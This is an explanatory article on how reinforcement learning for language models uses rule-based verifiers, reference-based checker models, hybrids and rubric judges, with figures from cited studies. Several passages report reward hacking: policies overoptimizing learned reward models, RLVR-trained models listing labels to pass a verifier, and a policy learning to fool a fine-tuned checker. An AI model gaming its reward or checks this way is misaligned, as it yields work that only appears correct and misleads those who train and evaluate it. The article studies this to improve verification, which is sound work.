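# Language-model verifiers in reinforcement learning: how they grade free-form answers and how they are fooled

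## Rule-based rewards and the answers they cannot grade

In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, a scoring procedure gives it a number, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In work on large language models, the model being trained is the *policy*, the number is the *reward*, and the *verifier* is whatever decides, during training, whether an answer earns reward. The policy receives only the reward, without an explanation. Each update makes some of the text it has just written more probable and some less, so scoring errors directly affect what the policy learns.

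A few lines of code can score a sum by comparing the model's number with an answer key. No such code exists for a medical explanation, a legal argument or a short story. Since about 2025, a growing number of developers have therefore used a second language model as the verifier, either to compare an answer with a reference or to apply a written list of criteria. This brings back a problem that affected an earlier kind of reward and that rule-based scoring had largely avoided.

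### Learned reward models

The earlier kind is the *learned reward model*. People choose the better of two responses to the same request, and developers train a neural network on many thousands of these choices until it predicts them well. The network outputs a single number, which serves as the reward. This works for any kind of text, since people can compare almost anything. But the network only approximates people's judgments, and reinforcement learning favors whatever raises its output.

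Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what this search does. Human labels are expensive, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the human. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, smaller proxy models learned from the labels, and the policy then trained on a proxy's scores. The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed with it for a while and then fell. Write *d* for the distance that the policy has moved from its starting point (the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ). Under reinforcement learning the gold score followed

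$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. Early on the α term dominates and quality improves. Further out the β term outweighs it, and the policy is collecting points for features of the text that raise the proxy's score without raising the gold model's. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

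More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They found that the attainable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. At that rate, doubling the gain would require raising the number of comparisons to its fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion.

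### Replacing the reward model with a check

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR, drops the learned model and rewards the policy when a check finds its answer correct. For a mathematics problem, the check extracts the final answer and compares it with a *reference answer*, the answer taken as correct. For a programming task, it runs the code against a set of tests. A *rule-based verifier* is a fixed program that does this checking. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, traces the term RLVR to the training recipe of the Tülu 3 models and credits the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with popularizing the approach.

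*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a simple reward with two equally weighted components, accuracy and format. For accuracy, a program checks the answer against the known result, or a compiler checks code against test cases. For format, the policy earns reward by putting its reasoning between designated tags. The quality of the reasoning did not affect the reward. Trained with this reward alone, and with no human-written solutions to imitate, DeepSeek's experimental model R1-Zero went from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition.

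The company says it left learned reward models out of the reasoning tasks because it had observed that they are "susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning". *Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward without improving on what the reward was meant to measure, as happens in the falling half of Gao and colleagues' curve. The company adds that retraining a reward model takes a lot of computing power and complicates the training pipeline.

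The argument applied only where answers could be checked, as in mathematics, code and logic. For general requests, such as writing and open-ended questions, *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the company went back to learned reward models, one of them trained on 66,000 pairs of responses that another language model had ranked. The final stage of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps, but the company used the preference-based reward only in the last 400, because using it for longer risked reward hacking.

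The training algorithm in that work, and in most work on RLVR since, is *group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO. The policy answers the same question several times (16 times for DeepSeek-R1), the verifier gives each answer a reward, and the algorithm computes for each answer an *advantage*, which says how its reward compares with those of the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

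Here *r*ᵢ is the reward of answer *i*, μ is the mean of the rewards in the group, and σ is their standard deviation. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. To keep the policy from changing too fast, GRPO caps how much any one update can gain from shifting an answer's probability and penalizes the policy for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. Older methods trained a separate network to estimate how well the policy would do on a question. Much of GRPO's appeal is that it uses the group's average reward instead.

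Suppose the policy answers a question eight times and gets it right twice, and the verifier gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If only one answer had been right, its advantage would have been +2.65, so a correct answer is reinforced more strongly when correct answers are rarer. Gupta and Joshi mention a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves out the division by the standard deviation. If all eight answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question.

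The formula uses only the rewards the verifier assigned, not whether the answers were correct. Gupta and Joshi cite an idealized analysis in which GRPO raises the probability of success above that of the starting model, and they note that the proof holds for any reward of 0 or 1. Success in this analysis means acceptance by the verifier, so GRPO makes wrongly accepted answers more likely along with correct ones.

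### Correct answers that rules reject

A rule-based verifier usually works in three steps, any of which can cause it to reject a correct answer. First, it finds the final answer in the response, typically by looking for the box the policy was told to put it in. Next, it normalizes the string, for instance by stripping spaces and formatting commands. Then it compares the result with the reference, either character by character, as numbers within some tolerance, or with a computer algebra system that can check whether two expressions are equal.

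*General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives three examples of correct answers that a rule-based verifier rejected in an attempt to extend RLVR beyond mathematics. One question asks for the work done in pushing a 1 kg box one metre across a surface with a friction coefficient of 0.5. The reference is "4.9 J" and the model answered "4.9 N·m", which is the same because a joule is a newton-metre. Another asks for the parametric equation of a line. The reference is "x = 4 + 8t, y = 1 + 2t, z = 17 − t", and the model wrote the same three expressions without "x =", "y =" and "z =". The last asks for two partial pressures. The model gave them in a full sentence, with the second as 26.32 torr, which is if anything more precise than the reference value of 26.3.

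*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows such cases in mathematics too. A verifier rejected 45° because the reference answer was π/4, the same angle in radians. It also rejected n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 for the number of ways to choose four things out of *n*, because the reference gave the same quantity in binomial notation.

Adding one more rule would fix any of these failures, such as a table of equivalent units, a pattern that drops "x =", or a conversion from degrees to radians. Ma and colleagues object that the list of rules has no natural end. Each discipline has its own notation, and some equivalences depend on the question. In the angle example, 45 without a unit would be correct if the question had asked for degrees and wrong if it had asked for radians. A program that receives only the two answer strings cannot determine which unit the question asked for.

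Some errors, though, come from simple differences in formatting. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their mathematical meaning, so any rejection is a provable error. Four widely used verifier configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two of these configurations came from the same library, Hugging Face's Math-Verify, yet they disagreed on about half of the pairs. With that library's default settings, 93% of the failures came from white space and punctuation, and could be fixed without a language model. For example, the verifier would accept an expression but reject the same expression followed by a full stop. These percentages do not estimate how often training goes wrong, because real models do not add stray full stops and line breaks as often as Xin's script did.

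### Counting the errors

A verifier can make two kinds of error. A *false positive* is a wrong or empty answer that it accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts. A *false negative* is a correct answer that it rejects. Two other common measures are *precision*, the share of accepted answers that are correct, and *recall*, the share of correct answers it accepts.

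A verifier's precision depends on how many of the answers it grades are correct, as well as on its error rates. In a made-up example, a strong model gives 1,000 answers, of which 800 are correct. The verifier accepts 688 of the correct answers and 6 of the 200 wrong ones. Its recall is 86% and its precision is 99%, but its false positive rate is 3%, not the 1% that the precision might suggest. If the same verifier grades 1,000 answers from a weak model that gets only 200 right, then at the same error rates it accepts 172 correct answers and 24 wrong ones, and its precision drops to 88%.

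Huang and colleagues ran the most direct test of rule-based verifiers on real model answers. They drew 1,000 questions from each of four mathematical training sets and collected two responses to each question from models of different strength. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, labelled all 8,000 responses by comparing them with the reference answers. Two human annotators checked 1,000 labels, some from a fifth, non-mathematical set, and almost always agreed with GPT-4o (Cohen's kappa was 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement after allowing for chance). The researchers then ran three popular rule-based verifiers on the responses of the strongest model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The figures are each verifier's recall on each set.

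| Verifier | Math | DeepscaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science (WebInstruct-Verified) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 58% |
| Hugging Face | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 47% |

Precision on the mathematical sets was about 99% or higher throughout, so an answer that one of these programs accepted was nearly always right. Recall was lower. Huang and colleagues highlight an average of 86%, but that figure is for the VERL verifier, as is the low of 78% on Skywork-OR1, the hardest of the four sets. VERL's program mostly matches strings and cannot interpret LaTeX, the typesetting code in which models write formulas. The other two programs can, and their recall averages 92% to 93%. So on ordinary competition mathematics, a well-built rule-based verifier rejects perhaps one correct answer in fourteen, which is a minor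 problem.

The verifiers did worse on WebInstruct-Verified, the last column, which covers physics, finance and other fields. The best verifier recognized 58% of the correct answers, and the Hugging Face verifier, about the best of the three on mathematics, recognized 47%. Rules missed around half of the correct answers even though Ma and colleagues had built the set by having a language model pick out questions with short, clearly verifiable answers.

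Recall also fell as the answering models got stronger. For the two DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which write out long chains of reasoning, the Hugging Face verifier's recall averaged 92%, clearly lower than for the weaker models in the test. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the questions that only strong models solve, which tend to have elaborate answers that can be written in many equivalent forms. If they are right, the verifier will become less reliable as a policy improves during training, because the policy will solve more of these questions.

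Rules seldom accept a wrong answer from an honest attempt, but there are exceptions. One program in Xin's audit allows a relative error of one part in ten thousand, so it accepts 10,001 when the reference is 10,000, as well as any whole-number answer that is off by one from a larger reference. A policy can also game a rule-based verifier. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained with RLVR that were asked to infer a general rule from examples, such as "trains carrying red cars go east", but instead listed the label of each case, which passed a verifier that checked only the labels.

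### What a wrong rejection costs

If the verifier in the eight-answer example misses one of the two correct answers, the one it accepts has an advantage of +2.65. The other has an advantage of −0.38, so the update makes it less likely even though it is equally correct. The policy learns to write its answers in a form the verifier accepts, which may be harmless. If the verifier misses both, all eight rewards are zero and the question drops out of training. This is more serious because it affects hard questions, where correct answers are already rare.

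Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, tried to measure how often a rule-based verifier is wrong when it rejects an answer. They had a 7-billion-parameter model answer each problem in a large mathematical training set four times, then asked two language models to regrade the 226,000 answers that a common rule-based verifier had rejected. They counted an answer as a false negative if both models judged it correct, and a manual check of 200 such cases found one mistake. By this count, 38.5% of the rejected answers were correct. The most common cause was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and then by notation, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other.

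The 38.5% is a share of rejections, although the paper's abstract describes it as a share of all responses. It is consistent with the recall figures above, because a verifier can accept most correct answers and still be wrong in more than a third of its rejections. In the made-up case with a recall of 86%, the verifier rejects 112 correct answers and 194 wrong ones, so 37% of its rejections are mistakes.

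Xu and colleagues trained two models with GRPO on 5,000 difficult problems, sampling eight answers per problem, and compared the rule-based verifier's rewards with the verdicts of language models. Early in training, the verifier rejected all eight answers for 50% of the problems, while the language models did so for only 35%. For about 15% of the problems, then, the policy had produced at least one correct answer but received no reward for it. This gap narrowed later. Over the whole run, the verifier rejected at least one correct answer for roughly half of the problems, and the share kept growing, probably because the policy tried more ways of writing its answers. These numbers may be high because the researchers chose problems that models had rarely solved according to earlier checks, and this filter is likely to have included some easier problems whose correct answers had been wrongly rejected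 by rules.

All of these measurements cover questions that someone had already judged suitable for rule-based grading, and many questions are not. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) counted how many real exam questions from Chinese sources have a single number or term as the answer, which rules can check. The share was 60.3% for mathematics problems and 45.4% for college-level questions from dozens of subjects, including medicine, law and economics. The remaining questions have answers that contain several parts or mix the result with its explanation. Reference answers in their mathematics test sets average between 34 and 54 words, depending on school level, compared with about one word in GSM8K and MATH, two collections used in much of the early work on RLVR.

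That contrast helps explain why rule-based rewards looked so dependable at first. Researchers tested them largely on material with one-word answers, and Xu and colleagues note that developers often leave out problems that rules cannot check, in both training and evaluation. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, models trained only on problems with easily checked answers did poorly on problems whose answers were hard to check. To address this, they kept the rules and had a small language model recheck any answer the rules rejected.

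## Checker models that compare an answer with a reference

A language model can compare two answers without a list of rules. It receives the question, the reference answer, the policy's final answer and an instruction to decide whether the two answers match. It writes a verdict, which a short script converts into the number *r*ᵢ in the GRPO formula. The rest of the training loop is the same as with a rule-based verifier.

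The instruction is in ordinary English. Huang and colleagues ask trained checkers to review the question, compare the two answers step by step, and finish with a boxed 1 if they are equivalent or a boxed 0 if not. In one of their examples, the rules had rejected π/4 and 45° as a match, but a small DeepSeek model multiplied 45 by π/180, got π/4 and returned a 1.

Designs differ in what the checker is given. Su and colleagues give it the question, the reference and the last step of the response. Ma and colleagues give it the question, the reference and a short answer extracted from the response. When Huang and colleagues used general-purpose models as checkers, they left out the question to keep the models from overthinking. Without the question, a checker has no more context for judging whether two answers match than a program that compares two strings. These checkers, like rule-based verifiers,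 do not grade the reasoning.

The checker also has to be cheap to run. Each training step in Huang and colleagues' experiments produced eight answers to each of 1,024 questions, or 8,192 answers to grade. Ma and colleagues considered Google's Gemini 2.0, a large commercial model, but judged it too expensive for training at scale. Many checkers in this literature therefore have between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, and they are often no larger than the policy they grade.

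### Why a reference makes grading easier

A checker that has a reference only has to recognize whether the answer and the reference mean the same thing. Without a reference, it has to determine whether the solution is right. Su and colleagues compare this to finding the first mistake in the solution, which can be as hard as solving the problem.

In their tests, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba with 72 billion parameters, answered only 22.6% of the college-level exam questions correctly. But when it graded answers to such questions against a reference answer, it agreed with GPT-4o almost perfectly, with a Cohen's kappa above 0.88 (above 0.86 for mathematics). Two language models can agree and both be wrong, but that is less of a worry here because Huang and colleagues' human annotators also almost always agreed with GPT-4o, on a different set of questions.

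Earlier work on language-model verifiers had to do without the reference. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, wanted to pick the best of several solutions to a problem whose answer nobody had supplied. The usual tool was a classifier, a language model modified to output a score instead of text. They kept the text. Their verifier, GenRM, reads a question *x*, a solution *y* and the instruction *I*, "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and its score is the probability it gives to "Yes" as the next word:

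$$r(x, y) = p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, I)$$

A second version, GenRM-CoT, writes out a check of the solution before answering "Yes" or "No". A written check can contain mistakes, so Zhang and colleagues sampled 32 checks per solution and averaged the scores.

In one example from the GenRM paper, a man cancels a $60 cable package and replaces it with Netflix at $10 and two other services at $10 each, with 20% off those two for buying them together. The solution being graded uses $10 as the price of both services together, which gives $8 after the discount and total savings of $42. A conventional classifier gave this solution a score of 0.999. GenRM-CoT recalculated the price of the pair as $16 and gave the solution 0.0015. A checker with the reference answer, $34, would only have needed to compare it with $42.

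Zhang and colleagues used a 9-billion-parameter verifier to choose among Gemini 1.0 Pro's solutions to the grade-school problems in GSM8K, and the share solved rose from 73% to 93.4%. A reference was still useful in training the verifier. GenRM-CoT needed thousands of written checks to train on, and those a model wrote unaided were often poor. Keeping only the checks with the right verdict did not help enough, because a guess is right half the time. So they showed the model a correct solution while it wrote the checks, then removed that solution from the training data.

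### Verdicts with a probability attached

Su and colleagues applied GenRM's probability score to reinforcement learning and put the reference back. Their checker may output only a positive or a negative verdict, with no explanation. The simplest reward is binary, 1 for a positive verdict and 0 for a negative one. They also define a soft reward, which takes into account how sure the checker was:

$$r = \begin{cases} \pi(1) & \text{if } c = 1 \\ 1 - \pi(0) & \text{if } c = 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

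Here *c* is the verdict, with 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, and π(1) and π(0) are the probabilities the checker gave to those verdicts. The last line covers any other output. If the two probabilities add up to 1, the first two lines both give a reward of π(1), the checker's probability that the answer is correct.

A checker might give four answers to the same question probabilities of 0.98, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.02 of being correct. If it outputs the likelier verdict each time, the binary rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and normalizing them as GRPO does gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. Soft rewards use the probabilities themselves. Their mean is 0.475 and their standard deviation is about 0.36, so the advantages are +1.42, +0.35, −0.49 and −1.28. The update now depends mostly on the two clear cases and less on the two doubtful ones.

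The same arithmetic can also reward a wrong answer. Suppose all four answers are wrong and the checker gives them 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.03. With binary rewards, the question would rightly drop out of training. If the soft rewards are normalized within the group, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the 0.02 difference, and the last answer gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as the only correct answer out of four would get under binary rewards.

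Su and colleagues trained a small checker to imitate a larger one. They first used unmodified models as checkers. A policy trained on a 72-billion-parameter model's grades scored 62.7% on their mathematics test, compared with 58.8% for a policy trained on a 7-billion-parameter model's grades. To get the larger model's quality with less computation, they ran reinforcement learning on 40,000 questions, with four answers to each. The larger model graded all 160,000 answers, and they fine-tuned the smaller model to reproduce those grades, using no human labels. Because the answers came from a policy in the middle of training, they varied in quality and were often untidily formatted, much like the answers the checker would later grade.

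### Small models trained to check

General-Verifier, the checker that Ma and colleagues built for *General-Reasoner*, uses the other idea in GenRM, reasoning before the verdict. It is a 1.5-billion-parameter model built from a small Qwen model specialized in mathematics. While assembling their question set, the researchers had Gemini 2.0 write candidate answers and judge whether each matched the reference, and they later trained General-Verifier on these judgments. Given the question, the reference and the extracted answer, General-Verifier writes a short chain of reasoning and then "true" or "false".

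The verdict is only one part of the reward. If the script finds no final answer in the response, because there is no box and no phrase such as "the solution is:", the policy gets −0.5. If it finds an answer and General-Verifier accepts it, the policy gets

$$r = 1 - 0.05 \times \min\left(10,\ |\ell_{\text{ref}} - \ell_{\text{ans}}|\right)$$

where ℓ stands for the length of the reference and of the policy's answer. An answer that differs from the reference by four units of length earns 0.8, and one that differs by ten or more earns 0.5. Ma and colleagues list no reward for an answer that the script finds and the verifier rejects. The natural value is zero.

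The stated purpose of the length penalty is to discourage excessively long output, but the formula also penalizes answers shorter than the reference. The penalty can also reverse the sign of an update. Suppose a group of eight contains four terse correct answers worth 1, one correct answer in a full sentence worth 0.5, and three wrong answers worth 0. The mean is 0.56, so the full-sentence answer has a negative advantage and the update makes it less likely. The penalty therefore steers the policy away from the kind of full-sentence answer that General-Verifier had accepted and the rules could not match, such as the one about partial pressures.

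To test the verifier, Ma and colleagues took 50,000 pairs of answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash had labeled as matching. General-Verifier accepted 78.7% of them and a rule-based verifier accepted 22.2%. The test measures only recall, because the sample contained no pairs that Gemini had labeled as not matching. It also compares General-Verifier's verdicts with labels from the same family of models that supplied its training labels.

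A checker can also give a verdict without writing out its reasoning. *xVerify* (2025) presents a family of such models, designed to score reasoning models in evaluations, not to supply rewards. They were trained mainly on long responses to difficult questions, labelled over several rounds by GPT-4o and human annotators. In the developers' tests, even the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, did better than every other method except GPT-4o. Huang and colleagues call xVerify a *discriminative verifier* because it outputs a decision with no reasoning before it, and they call General-Verifier a *generative verifier*. Papers use these terms inconsistently, and Su and colleagues call their checker generative although it too has learned to output only a verdict.

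It is not clear how much the reasoning contributes. Su and colleagues leave the question open for the simple task of deciding whether two answers mean the same thing. Huang and colleagues compared several checkers on their hardest material, the answers that the Hugging Face rules had failed to accept. Averaged over four mathematical sets, General-Verifier and the 3-billion-parameter xVerify both had a precision of 90%, but General-Verifier's recall was 86% and xVerify's was 78%. The two models also differ in size and training data, so the gap cannot be attributed to reasoning alone. General-purpose models did worse than either. Among them, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that reasons at length had the highest recall, at 59%, with a precision of 79%.

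Results from two companies, however, favor reasoning. According to Su and colleagues, the developers of Kimi k1.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, trained a reference-based checker for mathematics on about 800,000 examples and found written reasoning useful. ByteDance's report *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025) describes two checkers, Seed-Verifier and the more elaborate Seed-Thinking-Verifier, which analyses the answer at length before giving its verdict. The report gives two accuracy figures for each checker: above 98% and 82.7% for Seed-Verifier, and above 99% and 99.3% for Seed-Thinking-Verifier. ByteDance concludes that the simpler checker struggles with certain cases and that reasoning resolves them. It also says that detailed reasoning makes reward hacking harder, but Huang and colleagues found the reasoning verifiers in their tests easier to fool than xVerify.

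### Rules first, then a model

A *hybrid verifier* first grades every answer with rules. The answers that rules accept are rarely wrong, so those acceptances are final, and a model rechecks only the rejections. Xu and colleagues use their small rechecking model this way, and Huang and colleagues built hybrids of this kind from Hugging Face's rules and various checkers.

The effect on recall is easy to calculate. If the rules recognize a share *R*₁ of the correct answers, and the model recognizes a share *R*₂ of the correct answers that the rules missed, the hybrid's recall is

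$$R = R_1 + (1 - R_1)\,R_2$$

On the DeepscaleR questions, the rules alone had a recall of 93.5%. Huang and colleagues' main hybrid added a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which recognized half of the correct answers the rules missed. The expected recall is 0.935 + 0.065 × 0.50, or about 96.8%, which matches what they measured. Without the rules, the same model had a recall of only 77%. Its reasoning led it to reject plain matches that a simple program would have accepted, so the rules prevent these errors as well as saving computation.

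The hybrid never withdraws an acceptance, so it can lose precision only when the model accepts wrong answers. On DeepscaleR, precision fell from 99.5% to 98.6%. Huang and colleagues say that the hybrid keeps precision above 98%, but their detailed results for this DeepSeek model show 95.4% on Skywork-OR1, the hardest set, compared with 98.8% for the rules alone. Even if this loss is small next to the gain in recall, the share of wrong answers accepted may grow beyond its level in a static test, because GRPO reinforces them during training.

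### What the policy gains

A better verifier matters only if it trains a better policy. Su and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with different rewards, on 30,000 questions from each of their two datasets. With rule-based rewards, its accuracy on mathematics rose from 43.4% to between 56.5% and 58.5%, depending on which of three reinforcement learning algorithms was used. With binary rewards from their 7-billion-parameter checker, it reached 62.0% to 63.0%. The table gives the policy's accuracy in percent on the college-level questions from many subjects; before training, it was 15.0%.

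| Source of reward | REINFORCE | REINFORCE++ | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, binary | 24.2 | 25.0 | 26.3 |
| 72B model, binary | 26.6 | 30.3 | 28.4 |
| 72B model, soft | 30.3 | 28.8 | 30.6 |
| 7B checker, binary | 27.3 | 29.1 | 28.1 |
| 7B checker, soft | 31.2 | 29.0 | 30.0 |

The small checker does about as well as the large model it imitates and needs less computing time. The case for soft rewards is weaker than the comparison Su and colleagues highlight, 31.2% against 27.3%, suggests. With the 7-billion-parameter checker, soft rewards helped by 3.9 points under one algorithm, by 1.9 under another and not at all under the third. On mathematics they made almost no difference. Su and colleagues attribute this to the checker being nearly certain of its verdicts there, which would make the soft and binary rewards almost equal.

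As the training data grew from 20,000 to 100,000 questions, the policy trained with the checker improved from 30.8% to 35.0% on the college-level test, while the policy trained with rules declined from 26.2% to 16.9%. On mathematics, the policy trained with rules did well up to 60,000 questions, then lost more than eleven points by 100,000. In separate runs on two other question collections, the policy trained with the checker was ahead by about ten points on each.

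Two features of the experiment favor the checker. First, it is compared with a crude rule that accepts an answer if the reference text appears in it, which works poorly when references run to dozens of words. Second, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct graded all the final tests, and the checker had been trained to imitate that model's verdicts. A policy that learned phrasing that raises this model's grades would therefore score higher on the tests as well as in training. The direction of the result is believable, but the gap probably overstates how much a checker would improve on well-written rules.

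Ma and colleagues' main results show larger gains, but they are weaker evidence of the verifier's effect because the gains come from reinforcement learning, a new question set and the verifier together. Starting from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, their full recipe raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 47.7% to 58.9%, and on SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test, from 26.7% to 34.2%. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model of the same size trained mainly on mathematics, scored 59.4% on MMLU-Pro without General-Verifier.

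To measure the verifier's effect, Ma and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model twice for 120 steps, once with General-Verifier and once with Hugging Face's rule-based Math-Verify. Training with General-Verifier gave scores 2.0 points higher on MMLU-Pro (60.1% against 58.1%), 1.5 points higher on GPQA, a graduate-level test, and 0.4 points higher on both SuperGPQA and a group of mathematics tests. The Math-Verify run stopped improving on MMLU-Pro at around step 60, while the General-Verifier run kept improving, so a longer comparison might have shown a wider gap. Still, General-Verifier had recognized more than three times as many matching answers as the rules in a static test, yet its advantage after training was at most two points. Rules that miss many correct answers still reward some of them, and the policy can learn from those.

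Huang and colleagues found a gain of similar size in mathematics. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on DeepscaleR with GRPO and averaged its accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks. The best checkpoint scored 55.0% with rules alone and 57.3% with the hybrid that added the small DeepSeek model, which increased training time by 25.7%. Longer training did not close the gap. Most of the improvement came from AIME 2024, where accuracy rose from 15.3% to 20.4%, and Minerva Math, where it rose from 37.5% to 41.2%. The difference was half a point or less on GSM8K and OlympiadBench.

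A hybrid with General-Verifier as its model reached 57.0% on the same benchmarks. On DeepscaleR answers that the rules had rejected, General-Verifier had a precision of 90% and a recall of 80%, compared with 70% and 50% for the DeepSeek model, but it did not produce a better policy. A checker that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned themselves gained even less, because the policy learned to fool it. They also tried the 3-billion-parameter xVerify in a hybrid and report 21.7% on AIME 2024 near the end of that run, slightly above the others, with no sign that the policy had exploited it. All these comparisons are between single runs, so only the larger differences should be given much weight.

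General science offers more room for improvement, because rules accept only about half of the correct answers there. Huang and colleagues trained the same starting model on WebInstruct-Verified, the question set from *General-Reasoner*, and tested it on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The model scored 36.4% before training, 41.4% after training with rules, and 45.0% after training with the General-Verifier hybrid. They cite the 3.6-point gap between the two trained models as evidence that wrong rejections do more harm as questions become more varied. However, GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so the gap is about seven questions.

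### Answers that are hard to compare

The choice of verifier made a much bigger difference in an experiment at Meta, where the reference answers were complicated. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) presents the Principia Collection, about 249,000 graduate-level problems in mathematics and physics. Every answer is an equation, an inequality, an interval, a set, a matrix or a piecewise function. Rule-based checkers handle such expressions poorly. In one case Math-Verify failed to match −4*n*i with −4i*n*, apparently because the reference had the imaginary unit in a different typeface and the symbols in a different order.

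Aggarwal and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO, taking rewards only from Math-Verify, General-Verifier or GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight general-purpose model from OpenAI. They did this once on DeepscaleR, where most answers are numbers or short expressions, and once on the Principia Collection. The table shows the trained model's average accuracy in percent over eight test sets covering mathematical expressions, multiple-choice questions and competition problems. The average was 13.31% before training.

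| Verifier | Trained on DeepscaleR | Trained on the Principia Collection |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 28.67 | 16.30 |
| General-Verifier | 29.93 | 9.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.45 | 31.80 |

The weakest and strongest verifiers are less than two points apart with simple answers, in line with the modest gains in the other studies, but more than twenty points apart with complicated ones. Training with Math-Verify raised the starting model's average by three points, while training with General-Verifier made the model worse.

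In a static test of the verifiers, Aggarwal and colleagues collected 168 pairs of answers on which Math-Verify and OpenAI's o3 disagreed, and had people decide whether each pair was equivalent. GPT-OSS-120B matched the human labels in 95.2% of cases, o3 in 94.0%, General-Verifier in 82.7% and Math-Verify in 6.0%. Because the test includes only pairs on which Math-Verify and o3 disagreed, Math-Verify can be right only where o3 is wrong, so the 6.0% does not measure its general accuracy. The comparison between the language models is fairer, and it suggests that special training has become less necessary, since Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, reached 92.3% with only a prompt. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the best purpose-built checkers clearly outperformed older general-purpose models.

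General-Verifier was 82.7% accurate, but its errors were of a damaging kind. Its recall was 93%, slightly higher than GPT-OSS-120B's, while its precision was 83%, against 97%. Given the number of pairs, these figures imply that General-Verifier accepted 14 of the 93 wrong answers and GPT-OSS-120B accepted 2. In training, accepting wrong answers rewards the policy for producing them. Math-Verify's main fault in training was presumably the opposite, too little reward for correct work, and the policy still learned something.

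The policy's results fit that explanation. Its AIME 2024 score fell from 12.5% before training to 0.4% after training with General-Verifier, compared with 5.5% after training with Math-Verify. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that even a slightly imperfect verifier can do serious harm in training, but they do not establish which wrong answers the policy had learned to produce.

Ma and colleagues trained General-Verifier on short answers, and it worked well in Huang and colleagues' hybrids, where it graded short answers behind a layer of rules. In the Principia experiment it graded long expressions on its own, so its failure there may be due more to a mismatch between checker and material than to a general weakness of small checkers.

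GPT-OSS-120B had an advantage besides its size, because it had also produced the reference answers. The Principia problems are synthetic and came without answers, so Aggarwal and colleagues had the model solve each one eight times. They kept a problem if at least five of the solutions agreed and used the shared answer as the reference. Where the majority was wrong, the verifier would have rewarded the policy for repeating the mistake. The test problems came from other sources, and o3 graded the answers to those on mathematical expressions, so the policy's improvement does not depend on GPT-OSS-120B's grading.

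## Rubric judges for answers without a single reference

The answers in the Principia experiment were complicated, but each was a single mathematical object that a checker could compare with a reference. Advice to a parent whose child has a fever is hard to check this way, because two good answers may have hardly a sentence in common, and a third may be good except for one dangerous recommendation. For requests like this, developers use a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a good response, and a *rubric judge*, a language model that decides which criteria a response meets.

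The word "rubric" comes from education. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts rubrics by how finely they divide the judgment. A holistic rubric produces one overall grade, an analytic rubric grades qualities such as accuracy and clarity separately, and an atomic rubric lists statements that are each true or false of a response. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) notes that yes-or-no items are easy to add up but coarse, while written critiques carry more information but are hard to turn into a number.

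### From a list of criteria to a reward

Each criterion has a weight, which is positive for something the response should do and negative for something it should avoid. The judge reads the response and returns *g*ₖ = 1 if criterion *k* holds and 0 if it does not. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the verdicts as follows:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{k:\,w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

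The reward is the total weight of the positive criteria the response meets and the negative ones it avoids, divided by the highest possible total, so it lies between 0 and 1.

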